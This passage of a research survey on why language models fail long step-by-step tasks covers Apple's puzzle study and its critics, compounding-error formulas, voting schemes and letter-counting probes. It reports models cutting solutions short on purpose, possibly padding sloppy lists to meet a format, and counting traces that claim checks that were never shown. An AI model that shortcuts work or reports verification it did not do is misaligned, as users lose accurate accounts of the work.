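The early mistakes are odd because the three puzzles in the upper half of the table begin with the same moves. To move 12 disks to the third peg, the standard method first moves the top 11 to the second peg, and to do that it first moves the top 10 to the third. So the first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are the complete ten-disk solution, which itself begins with the complete eight-disk solution. A model that makes 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve has failed on moves that it got right in the smaller puzzle, so the moves themselves can't explain the earlier failure. Either the model approaches the task differently when there are more disks, or the difference is partly chance, which is possible with 25 attempts.

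Apple's researchers also checked whether unlucky random token choices caused the failures. They ran R1 at temperature zero, which always picks the most likely token. R1 then failed every eight-disk puzzle, though it had solved 18.2% of them with the usual randomness. With four blocks in Blocks World, its score fell from 44.1% to about zero. Random choice is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but mistakes that add up over many steps could still be, since the most likely token can also be wrong.

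The comment by Opus and Lawsen had meanwhile spread widely. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors and found its success "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a passage in which Lawsen writes that he had intended "obvious satire". He realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of similar quality.

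In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus treats Lawsen's admission that his critique was a joke as one more reason to dismiss the critics. But whatever Lawsen intended, his critique was correct that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution.

### River crossings with no solution

A boat with four or more seats can take any number of actor-agent pairs across the river. A smaller boat with k seats can take at most 2k − 1 pairs, so the limit is three pairs with two seats and five with three. Apple's researchers used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. All their puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, and a model that correctly replied that no solution exists got a zero. Writing less on these puzzles was also not a failure.

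The revised version keeps only puzzles with up to five pairs. The researchers explain the change by a shift in the "puzzle dynamics" at six pairs, which is an evasive description of a puzzle that has no solution. They are right, however, that accuracy still collapses without these puzzles. Most of the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 crossings, and the first illegal move came as early as the fourth crossing.

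In one published trace, Claude fails a puzzle with only two pairs. It rejects three legal positions because it overlooks an agent who is present. It then accepts a crossing that breaks the rules by putting actor 1 on the far bank with agent 2 while agent 1 is still on the near bank, and declares the result correct. The prompt had included a valid five-crossing solution to the same puzzle as an example of the answer format. The puzzle was solvable and the answer short, so the mistake must have come from how the model applied the rule or tracked who was where.

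Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and allowing ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with two-seat and four-seat boats, and reliably got even 100 pairs across. It did worst when a three-seat boat had to carry four pairs and especially five.

Large puzzles with a four-seat boat are easier than they sound, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across. No pair splits up, so the rule about agents can't be broken, and 100 pairs take 197 crossings, which require only iteration. This doesn't work in a three-seat boat, because a pair that rows over would have to row straight back. The solver has to separate actors from their agents and search for an order that keeps the rule. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also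 see five pairs as a special case with very few solutions. But their claim that more than five pairs in a three-seat boat leave more room for valid solutions contradicts their own formula, by which such puzzles have no solution.

Apple's researchers were surprised that Claude was nearly perfect on a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. Opus and Lawsen answer that each move in the tower follows from a simple rule, whereas the crossing requires search. Apple's researchers object to such explanations because an 11-move crossing has a far smaller search space than a 255-move tower. That is true for a solver who tries moves blindly, but a solver who knows the method for the tower doesn't need to search. The training-data and search explanations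 may be compatible, since a model is more likely to know a method if its training data contained many examples of it.

### Lists that end early on purpose

A model might also be able to continue but stop anyway. Opus and Lawsen cite another person's rerun of the Tower of Hanoi test, in which a model ended its list early, writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly argues that the falling token counts show models recognising that thousands of error-prone steps are a bad way to solve the problem. The Decoder quotes him calling this "evidence of good judgment".

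To show that the models knew the method, Opus and Lawsen asked them for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but ran too few trials to give a firm figure. They also describe the models as the same ones that Apple tested, although only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in both sets. The usual program is a few lines long and is identical for three disks and for fifteen, so the task doesn't grow with the puzzle. A model that can write the program knows the method, but may not be able to carry it out for a thousand moves.

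Stopping on purpose explains short answers better than wrong ones, because a model that stops at move 100 leaves 100 correct moves behind. Apple's researchers also discarded answers that ignored the required format, so some openly abbreviated lists may not have been scored. They evidently didn't score exactly 25 answers every time, since 18.2% isn't a possible result out of 25. It is still possible that a model treats the full solution as impractical, skips the careful work, and produces a sloppy list just to fill in the format. That would put mistakes near the beginning, which would fit the earlier mistakes with 12 disks.

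Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the reason to take such shortcuts. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position of the disks and asked only for a fixed number of moves. Each new request started from the position those moves had produced, so no single answer had to be long. Accuracy still fell as the tower grew from three disks to ten, and Gemini failed consistently at around eight disks, about where the models in Apple's study had failed.

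This is the best available evidence that the collapse on the tower isn't caused by long answers or reluctance to write them. It covers one model and ten attempts per size, so it can't locate the threshold precisely. It also doesn't identify what causes the collapse. One wrong move in any request ruined the whole attempt, so the model still had at least 255 chances to go wrong on an eight-disk tower. In each request, the model also had to work out which stage of the solution it had reached, which isn't necessary when writing the whole list of moves at once.

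In a second experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns and shared a record of the moves. They began to struggle at four disks. In most attempts they made only legal moves but shifted disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal. They also kept writing at length on the puzzles they couldn't solve, whereas the single model had written less per request once the tower became too large. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret high token use as a sign that a model believes it can find a solution. The token counts don't establish this, because two models that keep passing the puzzle to each other could produce just as much text without estimating their chances.

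### Puzzles solved with a program

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that Apple's study mostly measured a lack of tools. In their view, a model restricted to text has to simulate a person working by hand, writing out thousands of steps that it would normally leave to a computer. They call the difference between what a model can do with and without tools an "agentic gap".

They first gave River Crossing to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, without tools. It failed every non-trivial case, including five pairs in a three-seat boat, and in some attempts it concluded that a solvable puzzle was "logically impossible". They then let o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o run Python programs. Both solved the five-pair puzzle, usually with a standard program that searches all positions in order of distance from the start.

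With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o wrote a program for a faulty plan and returned the invalid result. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but its own simulation exposed the mistake, and it switched to a plan that keeps pairs together.

The 20-pair puzzle is one of the easy settings, as Gemini's success with 100 pairs suggests, although Khan and colleagues present success on it as far beyond the point where the model had failed. The five-pair puzzle is better evidence, because the same model failed it in text and solved it with a program. Still, the evidence is a handful of recorded conversations, with no success rates.

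Apple's researchers deliberately left out tools. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could give the answer at once. The restriction is necessary for studying why written reasoning fails, since a correct program would hide the failure, but it is pointless for someone who just needs the puzzle solved.

### From puzzles to reasoning in general

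Apple's researchers concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, defends the broader conclusion. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he argues that neural networks generalise within the range of examples they trained on but tend to break down outside it, a weakness he has pointed out since 1998. He finds the Tower of Hanoi a striking case because a program solved it in 1957 and beginners in computer science still write programs that do so.

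He accepts that many people would fail with eight disks too. But people invented computers to do such work reliably, and he expects at least as much from a machine that is supposed to match or surpass human intelligence. In *Seven replies*, he adds that a larger model may do better, but nobody can know in advance at what problem size it will fail. A model that succeeds with six disks but fails with eight gives an "illusion of mastery" to anyone who tested it only with six.

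Chan rejects the choice between real reasoning and mere memorisation. As The Decoder summarises his argument, people catch a ball using learned rules of thumb rather than by solving equations of motion, and nobody concludes that they don't understand how balls move. Language models also work with limited computing power and rely on shortcuts. Chan judges these shortcuts by how well they carry over to complex real-world tasks. He also asks why anyone should judge the language model alone, when a model with a simple code interpreter can solve the puzzle.

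Chan and Marcus disagree about what a correct program shows. Chan takes it, together with the model's explanations of the method, as a sign that the model understands the puzzle in a functional sense. Marcus replies that the model may only be retrieving code that others put on the web, which would be little help with a new problem. He could well be right about a puzzle as famous as the Tower of Hanoi. The Lua test can't settle the matter, because that would take a problem whose solution isn't on the web.

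The OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026 did have such a problem. Its success is strong evidence against inferring a general inability to reason from failed puzzles. A system that is bad at copying out a long procedure can evidently still be good at finding a proof. Marcus's narrower warning about reliability has held up better. In the April 2026 study of nine puzzles, a model's threshold on one puzzle was still a poor predictor of its threshold on another.

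## Small errors that add up over many steps

The models in Apple's puzzle study did no better at the Tower of Hanoi when their prompt included the method for solving it, so their difficulty was in carrying it out. The simplest explanation, which assumes no special weakness in reasoning, is that each step carries a small risk of error and a single error ruins the answer, so any model will fail once the procedure is long enough.

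### The arithmetic of long procedures

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out one step correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that a success or failure at one step doesn't affect the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is

P(success) = pⁿ.

Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms shows that the chance of success falls to s after n = ln s / ln p steps. For even odds (s = 0.5) and p close to 1, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at those odds. The table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

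| Step accuracy | Steps at even odds | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

To have an even chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes at least 1,023 moves, a model needs to get about 99.93% of its moves right, or make about one mistake in every 1,500 moves. Few tests of language models would distinguish that from perfect accuracy.

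*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show that shrinking gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last, step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. The number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without an error roughly doubles each time, from 69 to 138 and then 277.

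The formula fits Apple's results fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.3%. At that rate it should solve about one ten-disk puzzle in a thousand, so its zero successes in 25 attempts are unsurprising. The formula is less good at predicting where mistakes occur. If p is constant, the first mistake should come equally early with ten disks and with twelve, but the models in Apple's study sometimes went wrong sooner with twelve. That could be chance, but it is a reason to test the formula's assumptions separately.

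### Mistakes that carry forward

The argument is older than reasoning models. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grids and picking non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the largest sum. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. These scores are out of date, but the analysis of the errors is still useful.

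Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate result depends on earlier ones. This let them distinguish local errors, where the model has the right inputs but calculates wrongly, from propagated errors, where it calculates correctly with a wrong input. Propagated errors were usually more common. The models could do single steps, but an early error made every result that depended on it wrong.

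The researchers also proved a version of the formula that allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong after a correct one, and c the chance that a step happens to bring a wrong calculation back to the right value. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then in the simplest case

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers the case where a correct calculation stays correct, and the second covers the case where a wrong one recovers. Over many steps, sₙ settles at c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right answer by luck. With a 1% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, accuracy falls to about 9%.

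Accuracy no longer falls toward zero if a model can find and fix its own mistakes. If every step had a 9% chance of repairing an earlier error, accuracy would level off at 90%, however long the calculation. The exponential decline therefore depends on the assumption about recovery as much as on the error rate. Reasoning models learn to check their work, so their chance of repair, c, may be far higher than luck alone would give. But repairs can only help before the final answer, because a single illegal move in that answer was enough to fail Apple's test.

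Accumulating errors can't fully explain the 2023 results. When Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it became almost perfect on the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it wrote out the steps. A slightly larger multiplication needs only a few more steps, so compounding alone would have produced a gentler decline. The researchers argue that the model was matching patterns from its training data, since the partial calculations behind correct answers had appeared in that data more often than those behind wrong answers.

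They also found that the written steps did not always produce the answer. For four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in the steps. All of those answers would be failures under the pⁿ formula.

### Decisive tokens and routine ones

In 2023, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a more drastic version of this argument by applying it to tokens instead of steps. He argued that models which write one token after another are doomed on long outputs. With a 1% error rate per token, a text of 100 tokens would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

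Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens carry almost no risk. Once a model has begun a familiar phrase, the grammar and the preceding words nearly determine the rest. Errors cluster at a small number of key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

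where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. If each had a 1% error rate, the chance of a fully correct text would be about 0.004%. If only 20 of the tokens carried that risk and the others none, it would be 82%.

This is a good reason not to apply the formula to tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, or even stops growing, in which case reliability would stop falling with length. Their main measurement doesn't support that. They found that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays at 9%, k grows in proportion to n, and reliability still declines exponentially, only more slowly. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates on the same test.

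The number of decisive points in a long procedure grows with the number of steps, whether or not the same is true of essays. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi names a disk and a peg, and a mistake in either makes the solution fail, so every move is a decisive point. For puzzles of this kind, the formula applies only if its assumptions hold for individual steps.

### Running totals with planted mistakes

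Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives a model the plan and the knowledge it needs, so it only has to execute. They supplied the knowledge as a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn of a conversation they named one word as the plan, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total.

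The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of various sizes, which were not allowed to write any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by the fifteenth turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. The larger models lasted longer, although the task didn't need any extra knowledge they might have.

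The models did look-ups alone and additions alone almost perfectly. When they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, their accuracy slowly declined. Since the operations themselves are easy, the errors seem to come from maintaining the state while doing something else.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not count against later turns. The models were therefore making new mistakes more often, and the first assumption, that step accuracy is constant, does not hold here.

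The two obvious explanations for the drop in accuracy are that the text had become longer and that it now included the model's own mistakes. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier totals in the conversation history with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which is an effect of length. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect, but their accuracy also fell as the proportion of planted errors rose.

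Earlier mistakes therefore make later ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from the basic training of language models, which rewards a likely continuation of the text so far. The likely continuation of a list full of wrong totals is another wrong total. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the result can't be explained by some conversations being harder than others.

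With thinking switched on, however, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier total was wrong. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, Gemma3 models still got worse as the planted errors increased. Telling models to check their previous total was not enough either. The checking filled up Gemma3's context window, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

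Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons for the reasoning models' resistance. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or it may help that the software removes each turn's reasoning trace before the next turn, so the model starts the new turn afresh. The traces never referred to the earlier totals.

The second possibility limits what we can conclude about puzzles from this result. The planted errors were in brief answers from earlier turns, which a model can ignore if it works from the dictionary and the list of words. In a long puzzle, the model's mistakes are in the trace it is still writing, where Sinha and colleagues didn't plant errors, and the model needs that trace to keep track of the puzzle's current state.

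They measured the longest calculation each model could complete in one go by naming many words at once and finding the largest number of words the model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table gives the constant step accuracy that would produce the same result under the pⁿ formula.

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
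| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 managed five times as many additions as Claude, though their implied accuracies per step differ by only about 0.04 percentage points. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not get beyond six additions. The implied accuracies are only a guide, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, and can correct itself before answering. To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers also asked models to multiply a series of small matrices, where the order matters. The models again did far better with written reasoning, and could not multiply even two matrices without it.

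### An error rate that rises with depth

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, replace the constant error rate with one that grows. At step d, the chance of a mistake is

ε(d) = ε₀ + gd,

where ε₀ is the initial error rate and g the amount added at each step. For GPT-4o they estimate an ε₀ of 2% and a g of 0.1 percentage points, so the risk is 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. Adding up the risks over d steps gives an upper limit on the chance of a faultless run of roughly

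exp(−ε₀d − gd²/2).

The first term in the exponent is the ordinary accumulation of errors. The second grows with the square of the length, so accuracy falls faster and faster. At 30 steps the two terms are 0.60 and 0.45, and the formula gives an accuracy of 35%, close to GPT-4o's actual 34%. A constant 2% error rate would give about 55%.

The main test is a set of 5,000 puzzles in which the model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping adjacent items. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A program applies the model's swaps to the starting order and accepts any sequence that produces the given order. In a second condition, the model can pass the puzzle to a program that always finds the shortest solution. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

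| Swaps needed | Written reasoning | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11 to 20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21 to 30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31 to 40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41 to 50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

For the twelve models in the study, accuracy with written reasoning fell below 50% at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues call this point the deterministic horizon. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% with written reasoning and 76% to 94% with the solver.

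The comparison with the solver is limited because it only measures how much a perfect program helps when someone has already written it. Guo and colleagues describe the gap as an upper bound on the benefit of tools. The model only had to copy the two orders into a request and copy the solution out again, so its remaining failures were mostly formatting or copying errors. The solver also did better at every depth, so the comparison doesn't identify a depth at which handing over the work first becomes worthwhile.

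Other interventions helped little. Encouraging the models to reason at greater length raised accuracy by about one percentage point on the deeper puzzles, and telling them the optimal number of swaps raised it by four to seven points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions added six points on the shallowest puzzles but less than one on those needing more than 20 swaps. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a limit set by the architecture. They argue that as the trace grows, attention spreads over more text and picks out the current state less precisely. But one small model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence for such a limit, and their attention measurements show only correlations.

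It is also uncertain whether the error rate grows with each step. A constant rate fits GPT-4o's results clearly less well, but the researchers inferred the growth from final scores and did not measure it step by step. Deeper puzzles also tended to have more items, because eight items never need more than 28 swaps. If a list of 16 items is harder to rewrite correctly than a list of eight, the deep puzzles would have a higher error rate from the first step, and the scores would curve downwards in much the same way. Two of the study's other tasks varied depth while keeping the size of the state fixed, and produced similar 50% points. Depth is therefore a plausible cause of failure, but this doesn't establish that errors become more frequent along the way.

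The step-by-step record gives better evidence that step accuracy varies. Mistakes followed 3.1% of correct steps and 8.9% of incorrect ones, nearly three times as often. This agrees with what Sinha and colleagues found when they planted errors, although some of the clustering could be due to some puzzles being harder than others. R1's results on Zheng and colleagues' chains of equalities also suggest that step accuracy varies, because errors rose faster than they would with a constant risk per link.

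### Why the same model lasts longer on some tasks

A horizon of 19 to 31 steps seems hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 2,176 additions. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, completed more than 100 additions with at least 80% accuracy, but its accuracy on the swapping puzzles dropped to 50% at 29 swaps. So the difference can't just be that GPT-5 is a better model.

Part of the answer is that some steps require more work than others. After each addition the model has to carry forward one number, while after each swap it has to reproduce the order of up to 16 items, any of which can end up in the wrong place. The largest group of failed traces that Guo and colleagues classified, 35%, began with an item in the wrong position. Their models also had to choose the swaps, whereas Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan. In 21% of the failures, the model declared success before reaching the target,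 a mistake that is hardly possible when the researchers fix the number of steps.

The test conditions also held the reasoning models back. Guo and colleagues limited visible output to 8,192 tokens and ran o3 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, so they describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds. The smaller o3-mini reached 31 steps and o3 reached 29, which suggests that something other than size determined the result.

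The exact horizons are also somewhat uncertain. Llama-3.3-70B's reported horizon is 28 swaps and GPT-4o's is 22, but on puzzles with more than 20 swaps, Llama solved 24.6% and GPT-4o solved 28.3%. Both findings can be true only if Llama's accuracy drops sharply soon after its horizon.

The growth rate for GPT-4o can't be a general property of language models. Even if GPT-5 had started its additions with no errors, its 80% success rate at 2,176 steps means its error rate could have risen by at most about one ten-millionth per step, roughly ten thousand times less than the estimate for GPT-4o on swaps. How quickly errors accumulate depends on the model and on how much it must keep track of, so a horizon measured on one task can't be applied to another.

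### A million moves without a mistake

A well-known way to handle a small error rate is to repeat unreliable operations and compare the results. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a single run would contain about a thousand mistakes.

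The system first splits the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model produces just one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier moves. The model returns its move and the new position, which the software inserts into the next prompt.

This kept step accuracy about the same as the number of disks increased, so a larger tower evidently didn't make the individual moves harder. That suggests the accumulating text, or the prospect of a very long answer, contributed to the failures in Apple's study. Gemini had still failed at about eight disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it the current position, but their set-up had no way to catch a wrong move.

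The second part of the system is a vote on every move. The software asks for the same move several times, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong votes agree with one another. The correct answer then wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Reversing every vote in a sequence that the correct answer wins gives an equally long sequence that the wrong answer wins. The reversed sequence is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, where p is the step accuracy and k is the required lead. With a step accuracy of 99.9% and a required lead of three, the wrong move wins about one in a billion rounds of voting, and the chance of at least one mistake in the whole tower is about 0.1%. With a step accuracy of 99%, a lead of three gives only a one-in-three chance of finishing without a mistake, but a lead of four gives a 99% chance.

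The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain feasible. But there has to be a vote at every step. If each call returned a long series of moves, two correct answers would still agree, but fully correct ones would become rare, and the number of calls needed to find enough of them would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

GPT-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This depended on errors being largely independent. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a step most of the time, more votes only make that answer more certain to win. In a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds to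 settle.

Meyerson and colleagues found that these shared mistakes often came with rambling or badly formatted answers. Once answers passed roughly 700 tokens, the error rate rose from about one in a thousand to about one in ten. The system therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asks again. This hardly changed the average error rate, because such answers were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which several votes were wrong together.

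Sinha and colleagues had much less success with voting. At each turn, they took several answers from Gemma3-12B and chose the most common, using as many tokens as a chain of thought would have used. Accuracy barely improved. The model usually failed when it had to add two numbers per turn without written reasoning, so there was no correct majority to choose. Its earlier mistakes also stayed in the conversation and could influence every new vote. Meyerson's system instead begins each vote with a short prompt and a question that the model nearly always answers correctly.

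When a model works one step at a time, with each call given only the current position, it can't detect earlier mistakes, because a legal position reached by mistake looks like any other. *LEAD* (2026) applies this method to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and describes it as eliminating the errors that build up in the context. The system still has to get every move right the first time. That is possible in the Tower of Hanoi, where a known rule determines each move. In a puzzle that requires search, the model can carry out every step correctly and still reach a dead end, and it must then identify which earlier choice to undo.

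## Scanning, counting and keeping track of a long input

A written step has several parts that can go wrong in different ways, although the formula pⁿ treats it as a single event that succeeds or fails. Suppose a model must add up the Norwegian orders in a list of 100. At each step it must find the next order, copy it correctly and update the total if needed. It must also notice when the list has ended.

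A model can lose its place when looking for the next entry, because nothing marks where it is in the input. It has to locate the entry it handled last and move on by one. If orders 12 and 47 are identical, it may finish order 12 and continue with order 48, or finish order 47 and go back to order 13. Models also skip entries that are distinct, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it missed edges in the graph problems.

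The model can also miscopy an entry or add it to an outdated total. It can stop before the end of the list or continue past it with entries that don't exist.

The number of operations can also grow much faster than the list. Comparing every entry with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 entries and 4,950 for 100, or 110 times as many. At ten tokens per comparison, the longer list needs about 50,000 tokens. The model also has to keep track of two positions in the list at once. Sorting the list first would avoid most of the comparisons, but a model that sorts in writing has to copy the entries out again.

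### Counting identical letters

Counting identical items is one of the simplest kinds of iteration, because every update just adds one. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan gave 126 model variants strings such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many letters each contained. To measure a model's Stable Counting Capacity, they start with a target length of 32 items, draw 16 random lengths within 20% of that number, and divide the model's average error by 32. If the result is under 5%, they move to a longer target. If not, they search between the longest target the model has passed and the shortest it has failed.

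This test is lenient, since a model that is off by four on every string of about 100 letters still passes. The revised version, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), accepts only exact answers and covers 205 models. It gives each model one question per length, in ascending order from one letter. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it no longer gets most answers right. The median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The table gives the capacities of some models tested with reasoning off and on.

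| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because one scan of a model can differ from another by 20 to 30%. But Claude Opus fell by much more than that, from about 620 letters in version 4.6 to fewer than 160 in version 4.7, so newer models are not always better. The choice of symbols also matters. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters when they were separated by commas but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§).

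Accuracy usually fell from 80% to 20% within about a tenth of the model's capacity, so for a model that could count 100 letters, the drop took about ten letters. A small constant risk of error per letter can't produce such a sharp drop, because under the pⁿ formula the string would have to become about seven times as long for accuracy to fall that far. The wrong answers don't look like accumulated small slips either. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors in one scan, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low.

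Reasoning didn't help on the whole. Across the 77 models that Dai and Fan could test with reasoning both on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained a great deal, but it started from a capacity of only 12 letters.

### What the counting traces contain

Dai and Fan collected 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong counts and classified them with a language model's help. In 434 of them, the final number can't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces describe a method without carrying it out, some contradict their own answer, and others break off. One model was given 37 letters and wrote that it had "performed multiple checks" and that the count "now stands at 36", but it showed no counting.

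| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| Rechecked until the tokens ran out | 140 |
| Numbered the letters and stopped at a round total | 125 |
| Numbered the letters and ran past the end | 96 |
| Counted in groups and got the size of the last group wrong | 95 |
| Named a number first and then confirmed it | 57 |
| Used a valid formula with a number it had never measured | 56 |
| Left the result out of the final answer | 55 |
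| Described a method but did no counting | 47 |
| Counted a faulty copy of the string | 26 |

Stopping at the right place was a bigger problem than copying the letters. In 221 traces (almost a third), the model numbered letters one by one but stopped at a round number or went past the true end. It was counting the letters it had written itself and did not match them to the letters in the question.

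The figure of 434 is probably an overestimate of how often models make up a count. Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit counting the model did, and the figure includes traces that hit the token limit. Correct answers can also lack a derivation. One model gave up its tally at 93 but correctly answered 198, so some of the information about the total must have come from computation that the trace doesn't show.

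Dai and Fan tested whether models are unable to follow long procedures by giving three models tasks with distinguishable steps. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count about 90 letters, followed chains of about 300 words in which each word pointed to the next. It also kept a correct running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the most Dai and Fan tried. GPT-5 shows a similar contrast across studies. It counts about 100 identical letters, but it added up 2,176 numbers in the test by Sinha and colleagues, where each number had its own word.

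Models evidently have more trouble keeping their place among identical items than updating a total. A model can write "after *apple*, the total is 41" and find *apple* again in the list, but if it writes "after this *a*, the total is 41", the note could refer to any *a* in the input. Low scores at counting letters are therefore weak evidence about how models handle lists of distinct entries. They are more relevant to a grid with many identical cells, or to a search trace full of lines such as "Undo 3".

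Claude Sonnet 5 could also copy 448 letters exactly, five times as many as it could count. In principle, it could number the letters as it copied them and read off the last number. But numbering changes the text the model produces, and in the traces, models often lose the end of the string when they number the letters.

The first version of the study also claimed that counting competes with other reasoning for a limited resource, because GPT-5.4-mini miscounted more often when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question. The evidence in the revised version is weaker. Dai and Fan tested two models on five kinds of second task, five times each, and in each model only one task lowered the count by more than the controls did. The clearest case was Claude Sonnet 5, whose average capacity fell from 95 letters to 63 when it also had to follow a chain of words.

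### Old values that stay in the text

A model can retrieve the wrong value for an entry even when every entry has a name. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat". Each category's value changed between 3 and 400 times, with updates to different categories mixed together. At the end, the model had to give the latest value of each category.

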